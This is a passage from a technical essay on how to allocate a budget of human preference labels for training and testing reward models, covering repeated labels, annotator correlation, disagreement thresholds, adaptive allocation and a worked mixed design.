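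According to Dorner and Hardt, repeated labelling can still be better if unlabelled items are expensive, as in the sampling rule above, or if annotators' mistakes systematically favour the worse classifier. They define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole annotator population would choose, so their theorem applies to testing how often a reward model picks the majority's preferred response, not how closely it predicts the share who prefer it.

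Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reach a different conclusion for tests that use the whole distribution of labels. They fitted simulations to five real sets of labels. One simulated model answered as the human population would, and the other mixed those answers with random noise at a weight of 0.3. They looked for the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant difference between the two models. Accuracy compares majority answers, and total variation compares the proportions choosing each answer.

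| Labels about | Accuracy: total labels / per item | Total variation: total labels / per item |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 / 1 | 1,000 / 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 / 1 | 500 / 80 |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 / 2 | 1,000 / 140 |
| Tweets about work, first question | 250 / 1 | 250 / 40 |
| Tweets about work, second question | 500 / 100 | 250 / 240 |

The last column implies tests of one to eight items. In the simulation of the second question about work, nearly every tweet has the same distribution of labels, so one tweet is almost as informative as many. The sampling rule also gives many labels per item when items barely differ. But eight prompts are too few to judge a chatbot's reward model, because real prompts differ in many ways that the simulation leaves out.

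The method also samples as many answers per item from each simulated model as there are human labels. If people split 60–40, a single label and a single answer from a perfect model disagree 48% of the time. Taking 100 of each reduces the noise in both. A reward model outputs a probability directly, so a developer doesn't need to sample its answers. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't cover models with this kind of output.

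Single labels are enough to tell which of two such models is closer to the true shares (see the section on pooling). The test averages the difference between the two models' losses over a dataset, so the sampling rule applies, and one label per comparison is again best when comparisons are cheap.

Two other studies also disagree. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 responses per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. The second study also simulates responses from both models, so part of the benefit it found from repetition may come from measuring the models more precisely.

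### The price of reusing annotators

The calculations so far assume that every label comes from a different person. In practice, annotators label many comparisons, and their tastes affect all of them. Suppose that two labels by the same annotator on different comparisons have a correlation of ρ. Giving each annotator k labels multiplies the variance of the estimated average by the *design effect*:

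1 + (k − 1)ρ

In the linked layout from the first section, 300 people give 40 labels each. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so the 12,000 labels are only as informative as about 4,070 labels from different people. This number is smaller when annotators differ more. If half the annotators pick the longer response 80% of the time and the other half 40%, ρ is one sixth, the design effect is 7.5, and the 12,000 labels are as informative as 1,600 from different people.

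For estimating a population average, any number of labels from one person is worth at most 1/ρ labels from different people, or 20 when ρ is 0.05. At that correlation, the labels from the roughly 20 crowdworkers who at one point had produced 80% of HH would have been worth at most 400 independent labels.

Recruiting people costs money too, so the best number of labels per annotator follows the same kind of rule as before:

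k = √[(cost of recruiting a person / cost of a label) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If ρ is 0.05 and recruiting a person costs as much as ten labels, it is best to collect about 14 labels per person. Collecting 40 per person would be best only if recruiting cost as much as 84 labels. Repeated labels from the same person also have uses beyond estimating the average. Ge and colleagues need two linked answers per person to identify the type distribution, and embedding models need many more to place each person accurately.

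*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows that an analysis can underestimate how many labels are needed if it ignores that the same people rate many items. In the toxic-comment data, the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments. Drawing raters separately for each comment suggested that 500 labels were enough to detect the worse of two simulated models by accuracy. Preserving the batches raised this to 2,500. When the models were compared by the average difference between label distributions, the requirement rose from 500 to 1,000.

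These increases are approximate because the experiment covered only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The apparent fivefold increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. In a dataset where all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, keeping track of raters also raised the best number of labels per item from 40 to 100 on the same measure of average difference. With few raters, a test's result can reflect the tastes of the people who took part rather than those of the population.

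### How many repeats separate disagreement from noise

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many labels are enough to decide what to do about a contested comparison. Their rule compares lasting disagreement τ and the frequency of having no preference α with two thresholds. It then recommends averaging away the noise, personalizing, or asking more questions. Let Γ be the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, Q the number of comparisons, and δ the permitted probability of any wrong decision. The sufficient numbers for each comparison are

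- same-annotator repeat pairs: (32/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)
- single labels: (128/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)
- labels with an option to abstain: (2/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

The table shows the values of these formulas for one comparison with Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. It also gives a normal approximation for the earlier example in which 70% of people choose A, 12% contradict themselves and 24% have no preference. For the approximation, each estimate must fall within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time.

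| Kind of data | Sufficient number | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat pairs | 15,300 | 290 |
| Single labels | 61,300 | 470 |
| Labels with an option to abstain | 960 | 70 |

The gap exists mainly because the bounds must hold for every possible population. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the answers and so allows for the most variable answers possible. In the example, 88% of people repeat their answer, so the repeats vary much less than the bounds allow for. Requiring both estimates to be accurate at once would raise the last column by about 30%, which explains little of the gap.

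The calculation also squares μ, the gap between the shares choosing A and B. The bound allows for squaring to double any error in μ, but that happens only when people are nearly unanimous. With μ at 0.4, squaring multiplies a small error by only 0.8, so this allowance alone makes the required number of single labels about six times too high. The bound also divides the permitted error equally between the repeats and the single labels, although the two are unlikely to both be far off in the same direction.

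In simulations with a margin of 0.13, Saravanan and colleagues reliably recovered the right decisions using 512 single labels and at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels with an option to abstain. This shows the slack in the bounds, which would require about 9,100 repeat pairs and 36,000 single labels even for one comparison.

When the sample is small, the developer should correct a bias in the estimate of τ. The square of a noisy estimate of μ is larger than μ² on average, so the estimate of τ is too low by an average of (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of single labels. With ten labels and μ at 0.4, the bias is 0.084, almost as large as the margin.

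Even the optimistic figures add up to about 1,120 labels for one comparison, since each repeat pair takes two labels. A budget of 12,000 labels would cover ten comparisons. Estimating the average lasting disagreement over a dataset takes far fewer labels, because each comparison then needs only a few repeats.

### Choosing comparisons for repetition

*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) assigns each new label to the item where it is expected to improve accuracy most. If the share of the population that prefers A is equally likely to be any value beforehand, and the first two annotators disagree, a third label raises the probability of identifying the majority's choice from 50% to 69%. If the first two both chose A, a third label brings no expected gain, because A remains the better guess even if the third annotator chooses B.

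Collecting a third label only when the first two disagree is sensible for finding majorities, but it can distort estimates of shares. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A in every comparison. The average vote fraction for A will be 83% under this rule, because the developer stops early whenever the first two people agree. A developer can avoid this distortion by fixing the number of labels for each comparison before seeing any answers. Choosing the comparisons at random also makes the results representative of the whole dataset.

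### A mixed design for 12,000 labels

No single layout suits all of these targets, but a developer can combine them. Suppose that 500 identified annotators each give 24 labels on randomly assigned comparisons:

- 18 on comparisons that nobody else labels
- 4 on comparisons from a shared, randomly chosen set
- 2 repeats of shared comparisons that they judged several days earlier, with the responses in the opposite positions

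This produces single labels on 9,000 comparisons, five labels on each of 400 others, and 1,000 same-annotator repeats. The precision estimates below assume the Beta(3, 2) distribution of shares, a correlation of 0.05 between one person's labels, and a 20% self-contradiction rate, which is within the range suggested by the small study of ChatGPT users in the previous section.

| Quantity | Labels used | Value in the example | Approximate standard error |
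|---|---|---|---|
| Average share preferring the longer response | All 11,000 first answers | 60% | 0.7 points |
| Standard deviation of shares across comparisons | Five labels on each shared comparison | 20 points | 1.3 points |
| Fraction of label variation that is lasting disagreement | Shared labels and repeats | 50% | 3.5 points |
| Standard deviation of annotators' rates of choosing the longer response | 22 first answers per person | 11 points | 0.6 points |

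The third row comes from comparing two disagreement rates. Different people disagree on 40% of the shared comparisons on average, and the same person gives a different answer 20% of the time when a comparison is repeated, so half the disagreement remains after removing the noise. The standard error doesn't include bias from people remembering their first answers, and more repeats wouldn't reduce that bias.

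The fourth row covers only one feature, but the developer can fit a hierarchical or embedding model to the same linked labels. Using 500 annotators instead of 300 makes the sample of types more reliable, but each person's position is less certain because it is estimated from 22 labels instead of 40.

Reserving a quarter of the budget for shared comparisons and repeats only slightly reduces the precision of the average share, whose standard error would be 0.66 points if all 12,000 labels went to different comparisons. It affects training more, because the model trains on 9,000 comparisons instead of 12,000. If the model's error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, it will be about 15% larger.

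### Correcting the model with the shared comparisons

The developer trains a model on the 9,000 single labels and tests it on the 400 shared comparisons. Suppose the model predicts an average share of 63% across a pool of 100,000 unlabelled comparisons from the same source. On the shared comparisons, its predictions average 62% but the votes average 60%. Subtracting the two-point error gives a corrected estimate of 61% for the pool.

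That estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 points if the model's typical error on a comparison is 14 points. Averaging all 11,000 first answers gives a smaller standard error, 0.7 points. The developer could also use the other labels for the correction by training several models, each with part of the data left out. But even a model that predicted every share exactly would only reduce the variance of each label's contribution from 0.24 to 0.20, because most of the variation is between people's answers to the same comparison.

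The shared comparisons are more useful for measuring the model's error on individual shares. If the true typical error is 14 points, 400 comparisons estimate that error with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 17 points, after the previous section's correction for chance variation in the votes.

Knowing the error also shows how much weight to give a prediction. An error of 14 points corresponds to a variance of 0.02, while one label has an average variance of 0.20, so the model's prediction is worth about ten labels. If it predicts q and k of n new annotators choose A, partial pooling gives the estimate

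(10q + k) / (10 + n)

If the model predicts 70% for A and two of five votes are for A, the combined estimate is 60%. Combining predictions with five votes this way reduces the typical error from 14 points to about 12. The figure of ten labels is uncertain, because the interval for the model's error is consistent with about seven to 18 labels.

A developer won't know any of these variances before collecting data. *PainterBench* ran a pilot on 30 drawings, then used the lower end of the plausible range for ρ to choose the number of raters, which was 12. For preference data, a pilot with five labels on each of 100 comparisons would estimate the between-comparison variance of 0.04 with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.06, which is precise enough for the sampling rule. If preparing a comparison costs the same as a label, the recommended number of labels per comparison is three at the bottom of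 this range and two at the top.
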